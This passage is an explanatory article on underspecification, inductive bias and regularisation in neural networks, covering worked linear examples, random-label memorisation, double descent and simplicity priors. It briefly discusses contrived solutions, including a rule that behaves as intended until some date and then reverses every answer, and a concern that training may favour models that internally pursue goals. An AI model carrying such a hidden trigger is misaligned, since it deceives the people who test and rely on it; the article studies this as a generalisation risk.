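# Inductive bias and regularisation as remedies for underspecification, and why contrived solutions can survive them

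## Why training data leaves many solutions standing, and what can break the tie

In supervised machine learning, a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function, called the model, until the function reproduces a set of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the animal in it. The adjustable numbers are called weights, and a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, can have billions of them. The designer wants the model to give right answers on unlabelled inputs, but examples alone cannot guarantee this, because functions that agree on every example can disagree on other inputs. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner reach one solution when the data do not decide between several. *Regularisation* is the part of inductive bias that a designer adds on purpose. Both are candidate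 remedies when training could return the rule the designer had in mind (the *intended solution*) but could as easily return another.

### Many functions, one dataset

*Training loss* measures how far a model's outputs are from the labels, averaged over the training examples; zero means a perfect fit. To check that a model has done more than memorise, designers set aside a random part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and measure the share of set-aside examples the model gets right, called its *held-out accuracy*. Because the split is random, the held-out examples do not differ systematically from the training examples, so a high score is evidence that the model will do well on further inputs of the same kind. It provides little evidence of how the model will perform under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, such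 as scans from another hospital or photographs from another camera.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, and demonstrate it in medical and other models. Because the definition refers to held-out data, a bigger dataset from the same source does not by itself solve the problem. If two models agree on all inputs of that kind, more such inputs will not distinguish them.

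Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no attributes: its temperature, colour and smell. There are eight kinds of bowl, and 2⁸ = 256 functions that label each kind as tasty or not. Labels for six of the eight kinds eliminate 252 of those functions. Four remain, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds, and the six labels don't favour any of them. With thirty attributes there are over a billion kinds of bowl, and a million labels would still leave more than a billion kinds unlabelled.

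*No-free-lunch theorems* turn this count into a general result: averaged over all possible yes-or-no labelling problems, every learning algorithm scores 50% on examples outside its training set, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, summarise it. The lesson that Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw is that any procedure that maps data alone to conclusions must possess an inductive bias. (Real problems are not a uniform draw from all possible ones, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that they lean towards the simple; how far that justifies a preference for simple functions is a separate matter.)

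*Underspecification in deep learning* (Phuong, 2021) distinguishes two levels of underspecification: many functions can fit one dataset, and many settings of the weights can compute one function. The second is more benign. For example, if a model multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, the settings u = 1, v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½ compute the same function. No input, in training or in use, could reveal which setting the model has, and a designer has no reason to care which one training reaches. The redundancy still matters because training changes the weights and most penalties are computed from the weights, while the designer's intention concerns the function.

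### Ruling out and preferring

The usual definition of inductive bias goes back to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. *How to Shift Bias* credits Rendell (1986) with distinguishing exclusive bias, under which a learner never considers certain concepts, from preferential bias, under which it ranks some concepts above others.

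A convolutional network, the standard design for images, is the standard example of exclusion, or *restriction bias*. Its designer removes most of the connections from a general network and forces the rest to share weights, so that the network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. The network then mostly cannot represent functions that use a different rule at each position. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such restrictions are unnecessary and often undesirable, since the real regularity may hold only approximately. He recommends a flexible model with a soft preference. His running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. When the data lie on a straight line, that line is the perfect fit with the smallest penalty, and the model uses higher powers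 only if they are needed to fit the data.

Wilson's polynomial also shows that a preference doesn't rule out any solution. With 150 powers of x available, the polynomial describes simple data sensibly but can still pass through every point of pure noise. A preference favours some solutions over others, but enough data will override it, so *How to Shift Bias* measures a preference's strength by the number of training examples needed to overcome it. Only examples on which two solutions disagree can help overcome a preference between them, and an underspecified training set contains none.

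Biases also differ in where they come from. *Explicit regularisation* is deliberately added to training. The most common kind, *weight decay*, penalises the sum of the squared weights, or shrinks every weight a little at each step. *Implicit bias* is a preference that comes from the architecture or the training algorithm without anyone having added it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that researchers looked for implicit bias because networks with far more weights than training examples often predict well even without an explicit regulariser, so explicit regularisation cannot fully explain why they do. Researchers suspected that the bias came from gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

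### What a penalty can decide

A designer who adds a penalty asks training to minimise

J(f) = L(f) + λP(f),

where f is a candidate solution, L its training loss, P its penalty, and λ a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty against the loss. Suppose the intended solution f and some unintended solution g fit the training data equally well, so that L(f) = L(g). Subtracting one objective from the other gives

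J(f) − J(g) = λ(P(f) − P(g)).

The losses have gone, and λ, being positive, cannot change the sign of what is left. So f beats g exactly when P(f) < P(g). Doubling λ leaves the winner where it was, and so does dividing it by a million. Between two solutions that fit equally well, all that matters is the order in which the penalty ranks them. (λ still matters against solutions that fit *worse*: set it high enough and training gives up accuracy to save on the penalty.)

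For a network, P usually measures weights, so the penalty on a function is the smallest penalty among all the weights that compute it. In the model that multiplies by u and then by v, the weight decay penalty is u² + v². For a slope of a, this is smallest when u and v are equal in size, which gives a penalty of 2|a|. In a model with a single weight, the penalty would be a². Weight decay therefore penalises the same functions differently in the two architectures, and with several inputs it can also rank them differently.

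Wrong labels bring λ back in. Suppose 2 of 100 labels are errors, and L is the share of labels that a rule gets wrong. The intended solution now has a loss of 0.02, while an unintended rule that copies the errors has a loss of zero. The intended solution wins only if its saving on the penalty outweighs its extra loss, that is, if

λ(P(g) − P(f)) > L(f) − L(g).

With penalties of 3 for the intended rule and 8 for the copying rule, the intended rule is selected only if λ is between 0.004 and 0.16. Below that range, the copying rule is selected. Above it, the best total score goes to a rule that gives every input the same answer, which has a penalty of zero and a loss of 0.5.

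If the errors follow a simple pattern, the copying rule can incur a smaller penalty than the intended one, and then no positive λ helps. Held-out accuracy will not reveal the problem, since the held-out labels contain the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification and call them structural failures, because the data themselves favour the unintended rule. Their example involves no wrong labels. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model on data of that kind would have to use the ink, although there would be no ink when the network was needed for diagnosis.

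### Two instruments and one displacement

In a case small enough to solve by hand, a machine part moves left or right by s centimetres, and a model has to report s. Its two inputs are a gauge reading in centimetres, x₁ = s, and a separate sensor's reading in millimetres, x₂ = 10s. The designer trusts the gauge and intends the model to use it. The two instruments always agree in the training data.

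The model is linear: it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On the training data that equals (w₁ + 10w₂)s, so the fit is perfect whenever

w₁ + 10w₂ = 1.

This equation describes a line, and every point on it has zero training loss and zero held-out loss. The line includes the intended solution (1, 0) and also (0, 0.1), which does not use the gauge.

Now start gradient descent at (0, 0). Write m for the average of s² over the training data and take half the mean squared error as the loss, which comes to (m/2)(w₁ + 10w₂ − 1)². Its gradient is

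m(w₁ + 10w₂ − 1) · (1, 10).

Whatever the current weights, the gradient points along (1, 10), so each step changes the sensor's weight ten times as much as the gauge's. Weights that begin at zero therefore always have the form (a, 10a). If the steps are small enough for training to settle, it settles where a + 100a = 1, at

(w₁, w₂) = (1/101, 10/101).

The gauge then contributes s/101 to the output and the sensor contributes 100s/101, so about 99% of the prediction comes from the sensor, which the designer did not intend the model to use.

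Suppose someone mounts the sensor backwards when the model is in use, so that it reads −10s. The output becomes s/101 − 100s/101 = −99s/101, or about −0.98s. When the part moves 5 centimetres to the right, the model outputs 4.9 centimetres to the left. The intended solution would still output s.

This end point, (1/101, 10/101), is the point on the line nearest the origin, which makes it the perfect fit with the smallest *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, prove that gradient descent from zero, with a small enough fixed step, converges to the smallest-norm solution in linear regression with more weights than examples, provided that no example is a linear combination of the others. Vardi states a broader version, in which training ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the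 starting weights. If the weights had started at (0.5, 0), they would have ended near (0.505, 0.0495), and the two instruments would have contributed almost equally to the prediction.

Explicit weight decay ranks the solutions in the same way. The squared norm of the intended solution is 1, against 1/101 for the winner, so the intended solution's penalty is 101 times as large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result that, as the penalty strength λ shrinks towards zero, linear regression with a squared-weight penalty converges to the smallest-norm perfect fit, which gradient descent from zero reaches without a penalty. A larger λ does not help here. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), the best weights are (a, 10a) with a = m/(101m + λ). Raising λ makes the outputs smaller, but 99% of each output still comes from the sensor.

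Preferring sparser solutions doesn't help either. Vardi describes a network in which each effective weight is a difference of two squares. When training starts from very small values, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of *absolute* weights, which on this problem is (0, 0.1). This solution gives the gauge no weight, so its output is −s when the sensor is reversed.

What does change the outcome is the unit in which the sensor reports:

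| Sensor's unit | x₂ in training | Weights reached from zero | Share of the prediction from the sensor | Output with the sensor reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| millimetres | 10s | (0.0099, 0.099) | 99% | −0.98s |
| centimetres | s | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0 |
| decimetres | 0.1s | (0.99, 0.099) | 1% | 0.98s |

The three rows have the same instruments, displacements and designer's intention, and differ only in encoding. Changing the encoding takes the model from almost complete reliance on the sensor to almost none. A feature with large numerical values needs only a small weight, which incurs a small penalty, and the penalty has no term for which instrument the designer trusts.

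Statisticians have long known that a penalty's effect depends on the units of the inputs. For this reason, the University of Helsinki's course notes *HDS6 penalized regression* prescribe rescaling all inputs to a common standard before applying a penalty. Here that produces the middle row, which treats the instruments equally and gives zero whenever they contradict each other. The result can also depend on how the inputs are rescaled. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) shows that different methods yield different coefficients for yes-or-no inputs when one value is much more common than the other.

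Scale has a similar effect in neural networks, even when the data do not leave a tie. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data with a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a less reliable feature that agreed 85% of the time, then made the less reliable one 64 times larger. Nonlinear networks relied on the large feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear models showed little of this bias. That fits the arithmetic above, because the two features were not perfect copies, so the examples could determine both weights of a linear model and there was no tie for the norm to break. The nonlinear networks over-relied on the large feature despite this evidence. In synthetic images of a circle and a square, a standard image network also favoured whichever shape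 covered more pixels.

### Shortcuts and contrived solutions

The model that relies on the sensor has taken a *shortcut*: a simple unintended rule that fits the training data because of a coincidence in how the data were collected. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a visual example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout and fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned the corners. (A convolutional network, they note, could not have taken this shortcut. This is a restriction bias doing its job, for a designer who knew in advance that position was irrelevant.)

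A *contrived solution* fits all the training data by an elaborate route that nobody intended, such as a memorised table of answers or a condition that training never tested. A memorised table usually fails on held-out data, but a rule with an untested condition may pass. Suppose every displacement in the training data is below 50 centimetres, and a model reads the gauge correctly up to ten metres but adds a growing error beyond that. It passes any held-out test drawn from the same machine. The linear model above cannot express such a rule, but a neural network can, with one extra unit that stays at zero until x₁ passes 1,000.

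Gradient descent alone would leave that unit unchanged, because a unit that is inactive on every training example does not affect the loss and receives no gradient. Weight decay would shrink its weights towards zero, because they add to the penalty without improving any prediction. A complexity penalty can therefore work against contrived solutions, provided that it penalises them more than the intended rule and that they do not fit the training data better by reproducing wrong labels. It does not work in this way against a shortcut. Reading only the sensor is as simple as reading only the gauge, and with the sensor in millimetres the squared weight is a hundred times smaller, so a stronger preference for small weights would not help the designer remove the shortcut.

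## Image classifiers that fit random labels

Ordinary image classifiers can memorise random labels, with or without the usual regularisers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave each training image a random label, so that a dog might be labelled "airplane", and kept that label fixed throughout training. They then trained networks with the same settings they had used for the correct labels.

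Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates each gradient step from a small random batch of examples. They switched three regularisers on and off: weight decay; *data augmentation*, which trains on altered copies of each image, such as random crops, under the original label; and *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. On CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, along with two *perceptrons*, which are general networks without the convolutional restriction. All four had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights.

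| Network (CIFAR-10) | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither | Random labels, neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 89.05% | 89.31% | 86.03% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 81.22% | 79.66% | 77.36% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | not run | not run | 53.35% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | not run | not run | 50.39% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

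The table gives test accuracy. Training accuracy was above 99% in every cell, including the random-label column, where test accuracy was the 10% expected from guessing. With correct labels, weight decay changed test accuracy by less than two percentage points, and cropping added three or four.

On ImageNet, with a larger Inception network, the regularisers mattered more:

| Labels (ImageNet) | Regularisers on | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
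| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| correct | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| correct | augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| correct | weight decay | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| correct | none | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| random | weight decay | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| random | none | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The network memorised over a million arbitrary labels even with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the perceptrons also fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, but AlexNet failed to converge on them, though it fitted the correct labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues mention this failure in one sentence and don't pursue it. They report no random-label run with data augmentation, the regulariser that helped most, so their results don't show whether it would prevent memorisation.

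### When the labels have a pattern

When labels are random, there is no intended solution to find, because no rule connects an image to its label. A classifier can fit the training set perfectly only by memorising it, and among perfect fits a penalty can only favour one memorised solution over another. Weight decay could have prevented memorisation only by penalising all these solutions so heavily that training ended with a worse fit, and at ordinary strengths it mostly didn't.

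With correct labels, the intended solution fits the training data again, but so do lookup tables. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction is close to a lookup table. It reduces each image to one number, sorts the images by that number, and adds one unit per image that is zero for all earlier images and positive from that image onward. Taken in order, each unit corrects the output for its own image without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

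The same construction can be applied to all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with correct labels for the training images and wrong labels for the test images. Zhang and colleagues cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352 and the network needs 122,352 weights, about a tenth as many as the smallest network they trained. The constructed network would classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Inception, trained without random crops or weight decay, also classified every training image correctly, but it got 86% of the test images right. Since a perfect fit to the training labels allows either result, something else in the training procedure favoured the better one.

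The experiment shows that training can find a contrived solution when nothing better fits the data, but not that it would do so when a rule also fits. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing each label with a random one with some probability, which they varied. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. So a network can learn the remaining pattern and also memorise the exceptions.

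The networks' ability to fit random labels rules out one explanation of good test results, that architecture and training together allow only simple functions. If they did, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, training error on random labels would have been high. Any bias these networks have towards simple functions must therefore be a preference that the data can override, not a restriction.

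### Starting from a memorised table

That preference depends on where training starts. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then trained it further on the original images with the correct labels. Preparing the bad starting point requires no knowledge of the correct labels.

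Their detailed results are for ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They added weight decay, data augmentation and *momentum* to plain SGD in every combination. (Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, here 0.9, to each new one.) Training accuracy was practically 100% throughout, and test accuracy was as follows:

| Added to plain SGD | Started from random weights | Started from a fit to random labels |
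| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In the top row, training the same architecture with the same algorithm on the same correct labels produces two perfect fits to the training data whose test accuracies differ by almost 29 points. The pattern held across four architectures and four datasets, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 points under plain SGD and hardly at all with all three additions.

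The linear model of the two instruments depends on its starting weights in the same way. Its loss gradient always points along (1, 10), so plain gradient descent never changes the component of the starting weights perpendicular to that direction. Weight decay multiplies that component by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size, and eventually shrinks it to almost nothing. With the step sizes, penalty and training length that Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink to about 4% of its starting value.

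The measurements fit this explanation. Plain SGD moved the ResNet18 weights from the bad start by about 0.2 times the size of the final weights. With all three additions, the distance was 12.4 times the size of the final weights, so the starting weights must have been at least eleven times as large as the final ones, and most of the movement must have been the weights shrinking.

Shrinkage can't explain the momentum result, however. Momentum is not a penalty, and in the linear model it would not change the idle part of the weights. Yet momentum alone repaired the damage more fully and more reliably than weight decay did. It may have worked by lengthening the steps. Liu and colleagues note that a few iterations with very large steps could also free plain SGD from a bad start, but they do not settle the mechanism.

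### Two verdicts on regularisation

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good test results. Liu and colleagues concluded that it plays "a far more important role" than researchers had understood. Their experiments conflict less than their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues started every network from fresh random weights. From there, plain training already leads to a reasonable solution, and regularisation adds only a few points on CIFAR-10. They also used momentum in all their CIFAR-10 runs, including those they describe as unregularised, so their "neither" column corresponds to the momentum row of Liu and colleagues, where the starting point hardly matters.

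The verdicts also depend on a broad use of the word "regularisation". *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), which republished the results of Zhang and colleagues, described regularisation as breaking ties in favour of the least complex solution. That description fits weight decay, but data augmentation works by adding examples on which the tied solutions disagree. A designer who trains a network on shifted crops adds the information that position is irrelevant, and a lookup table keyed to exact pixels no longer fits the training data. In both sets of experiments, augmentation raised test accuracy more than weight decay did, as one would expect if the information about the intended solution came from the designer and not from a general preference for small weights.

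The best solution under weight decay may also be hard to reach. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay requires both large overparametrization and initialization*, studied two-layer networks whose units each output a positive value on some training examples, called the unit's pattern, and zero on the others. With n examples of d numbers each, there are at most on the order of min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) patterns. Some best solution uses at most n + 1 units. If the network's random starting weights happen to supply units with the right patterns, the surrounding region contains a best solution and no worse point where training could get stuck. To be likely to include those patterns by chance, a network needs a width comparable to the number of possible patterns.

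For 20 examples of ten numbers each, that means about a million units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without weight decay, an earlier result they cite requires a width of only about n/d, here two, for inferior resting points to be rare. They prove that the large width is necessary for some datasets, and that a network started from very small weights can settle in an inferior solution at any width. "Inferior" here refers to the penalised loss, not to accuracy on new inputs. Training can therefore fail to reach the solution that the penalty ranks first.

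### Why test error can fall, rise and fall again

Network size affects how strongly a preference among solutions can influence the result, and the clearest evidence is a pattern called *double descent*. Classical statistics predicts that, as a model grows, test error first falls as the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises as it begins to fit noise. In double descent, the error then falls a second time. Error peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data.

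Linear regression shows the mechanism exactly. Take n training examples whose p inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and add random noise with variance σ² to the labels. Gradient descent starts from zero, so when several perfect fits exist it finds the one with the smallest norm. The noise then adds to the expected squared error on new inputs an amount equal to

σ²p / (n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and

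σ²n / (p − n − 1) when p > n + 1.

With 100 examples and σ² = 1:

| Inputs p | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error due to noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

Below the threshold the model can't fit all the noise, and much of it averages out. Close to the threshold it has barely enough weights to fit every noisy label, and often needs huge ones to do it. Far above the threshold many combinations of weights fit, including some with small weights. The smallest-norm fit spreads the noise thinly over many inputs, and on a new example most of it cancels. (The first descent, which this table omits, comes from the real pattern: a model with too few inputs can't express it.)

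Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in image classifiers trained with some wrong labels and in machine translation. The curve depends on the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, which Lafon and Thomas call its effective model complexity. Longer training increases this number and weight decay reduces it, so either can move a network across the threshold. More data can push a network back towards the peak. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a case in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* where four and a half times as much training data led to a higher test loss.

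The peak appears only in some deep learning settings. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that wrong labels strengthen it and that it doesn't appear for some combinations of network and task, although larger networks still had lower test error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models or vision transformers improve with size. One likely reason is early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The peak is therefore better evidence of how a preference affects the choice among solutions that fit the training data perfectly than of what to expect from a large model in practice.

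### Larger networks and the strength of the bias

Hubinger's explanation is that, at the threshold, SGD has perhaps one realistic way to fit the data, so its inductive bias has nothing to choose between. Past the threshold it has many, and the bias decides. Part of this can be made exact. If a larger network can copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, every perfect fit of the smaller network is available to the larger one at the same weight decay penalty. The smallest penalty among perfect fits can therefore only fall or stay level as the network grows. (Whether training finds that fit is a separate matter, as Boursier and colleagues show.)

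In a comment on Hubinger's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that a preference acts throughout training and so should already have helped at the threshold. He then suggested that a preference can have an effect only if the weights can move in some direction without worsening the fit, and that there may be no such direction when there are as many examples as weights. This agrees with the linear calculation, but Shah thought it did not explain well why the same curve appears when a network of fixed size trains for longer.

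Following the inductive bias more closely helps only if the bias favours the intended solution. In the two-instrument example, adding the millimetre sensor to a model that read only the gauge would lower the smallest norm among perfect fits, but it would also make the prediction depend almost entirely on the sensor. The larger model would fit the bias better while moving further from the solution the designer intended. The same kind of harm appears in real networks trained on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

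In a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that larger models with zero training error generalise better because they fit SGD's inductive biases better. If those biases amount roughly to simplicity, the larger models must be simpler than the smaller ones, despite having more weights. He wanted to know whether training favours models that internally search for ways to achieve a goal. He considered such models simple, in the sense of compact.

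### Smoothness and short descriptions

A commenter on that post, John_Maxwell, replied that "simple" referred to two different properties. One is smoothness, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. The other is *description length*, the length of the shortest description that reproduces the function. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Some techniques affect only one of these properties, as when weight decay makes a model smoother or rounding the weights to fewer digits shortens its description. Even if SGD tends to find smooth functions, it may not find compact ones of the kind that concerned Hubinger.

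The objection matters for contrived solutions generally. A rule that behaves as intended until some date and then reverses every answer takes only a few more words to state than the intended rule, so a preference for short descriptions barely penalises it. A preference for smoothness could penalise the abrupt reversal heavily, but only if it extends to inputs far from the training data.

Experiments have found both smoothness and compressibility in large networks. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured how sharply the loss changes around training images and found that this sharpness rises and then falls as networks grow. This is evidence of smoothness near the training data, but the measurements don't cover distant inputs. Wilson points out that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, meaning they have shorter descriptions, while fitting the data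 about equally well. The two properties may often improve together, but neither result shows that they are interchangeable.

A small norm is also an unreliable proxy for either. Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest-norm perfect fit to a set of handwritten digits, which had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a filter that picks out local edges and textures, the norm rose to about 390 and the test error halved. Changing the encoding changed what the norm measured, as changing the sensor's units did.

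Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, tried to measure the preference directly. If training stops where loss plus some unknown penalty R is smallest, the two gradients must cancel there:

−∇L = ∇R.

Because the loss gradient is computable, one can choose a family of penalties and find the member that best matches it. The method recovered known penalties of moderate strength from networks trained with them. For early stopping in linear regression, it recovered the weight penalty that theory predicts. For digit classifiers trained with dropout, the best-fitting weight decay penalty explained only a small part of the gradient, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the originals' test performance. A standard regulariser can therefore have effects that a penalty on large weights doesn't capture.

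The method also misses some preferences. At a perfect fit the loss gradient is zero, so the equation gives a penalty with zero gradient. Rudoler and colleagues can also compare each training step with the loss gradient, but ordinary gradient descent follows that gradient exactly. In the two-instrument model, both comparisons would show no regularisation, even though training from zero reliably reaches the smallest-norm solution.

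## Counting the functions that fit, and asking which one training finds

When a problem is small enough, researchers can measure a network's preference among perfect fits by sampling, without looking at gradients. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used inputs of seven bits, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. A yes-or-no function on them is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained a network on the right answers for 64 inputs and tested it on the other 64. Any set of answers to those other 64 is consistent with the training data, so there are 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) perfect fits, of which only one is the intended solution.

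A learner that picked one of these fits uniformly at random would in effect toss a coin for every test input. Its chance of getting 58 or more of the 64 right would be about one in 220 billion. Neural networks do far better than this when the intended function has a simple pattern, so they must strongly favour some of the 2⁶⁴ fits.

### The measured prior over functions

The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. To measure it, Mingard and colleagues took a network with ten layers of 40 units and drew its weights 100 million times from a bell curve centred on zero. For each draw they recorded the network's outputs for all 128 inputs. Some functions came up repeatedly, and these were the simple ones. If every function were equally likely, a repeat among 100 million draws would be extraordinarily unlikely.

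"Simple" here refers to a particular measure. Mingard and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and computed its Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure related to file compression that is low for strings built from repeated patterns. It stands in for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, which no algorithm can compute in general. Writing K for the complexity of f, they found that with a moderate spread of starting weights the prior falls roughly as

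P(f) ∝ 2⁻ᴷ,

so that each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability.

This rate matters because the number of functions of complexity K grows as about 2ᴷ, as fast as the probability of each one falls. The total probability of computing *some* function of that complexity is the number of functions times the probability of each, so the two factors cancel and the total is nearly the same at every level of complexity.

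The cancellation is sensitive to how fast the prior falls. If the prior fell as 2⁻ᵃᴷ for some number a, the total at complexity K would be proportional to 2⁽¹⁻ᵃ⁾ᴷ. The table compares the totals at complexities 20 and 100.

| a | One simple function against one complex function | All complex functions against all simple functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | equally likely | 10²⁴ times as likely |
| 0.5 | 10¹² times as likely | 10¹² times as likely |
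| 0.9 | 5 × 10²¹ times as likely | 256 times as likely |
| 1 | 10²⁴ times as likely | equally likely |

In the third row, a network is more than 10²¹ times as likely to compute any given simple function as any given complex one, yet it still computes complex functions 256 times as often as simple ones. A network can therefore be strongly biased towards simple functions and still compute mostly complex ones.

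Mingard and colleagues produced a case of this kind by increasing the spread of the starting weights eightfold. Each unit in their network passes its input through tanh, an S-shaped curve, and with large weights small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this regime chaotic. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That gives each a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, too low to show up in 100 million draws, so the estimate has to be an extrapolation. Complex functions are so much more numerous that random weights still almost always gave one.

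### From the prior to the trained network

The two starting spreads led to very different trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained each version from 1,000 random starts, stopping when it first fitted all 64 training examples. On simple targets, the network with smaller starting weights made far fewer test errors. The function it found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the network with larger starting weights usually found one more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simple functions doesn't help.

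In a further test they capped complexity, discarding any solution above a chosen level. All the learners did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, a learner that chose uniformly among the functions that fit the data made steadily more errors, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. The strongly biased network's error rate hardly changed, because the additional functions, though available to it, had too little total probability to affect the outcome much.

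Can the prior predict what training will find? Suppose training amounted to drawing random weights until the network fitted the data. A function that fits would then turn up with probability

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data),

where P(data) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit. The data eliminate functions and leave the relative probabilities of the survivors unchanged. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs survives m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. After 20 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs still has a 12% chance of surviving, while one that is wrong on half of them survives about one time in a million.

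At each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured total probability by this survival chance, averaged over the five most accurate functions they knew of at that level. The result captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found, for three targets, several training set sizes and both spreads of starting weights. Averaging over fifty functions, or using only one, made little difference.

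This is good evidence that most of the preference is in place before training starts. Increasing the starting weights also changes how gradient descent proceeds, so the drop in accuracy alone would not have isolated the prior as the cause, but the same formula predicted the behaviour of both networks. However, the prediction requires knowing the target, and it concerns levels of complexity, not individual functions. It also applies only to networks that start from random weights. The networks that Liu and colleagues first trained on random labels began their later training from weights that a random draw would practically never produce.

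Real images allow too many functions to count, so Mingard and colleagues measured test error instead. It rose with larger starting weights and more layers on both MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, as the theory suggests. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the gap between strongly and weakly biased networks narrowed. They set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, and leave open how training methods improve on that baseline.

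### Training by guesswork

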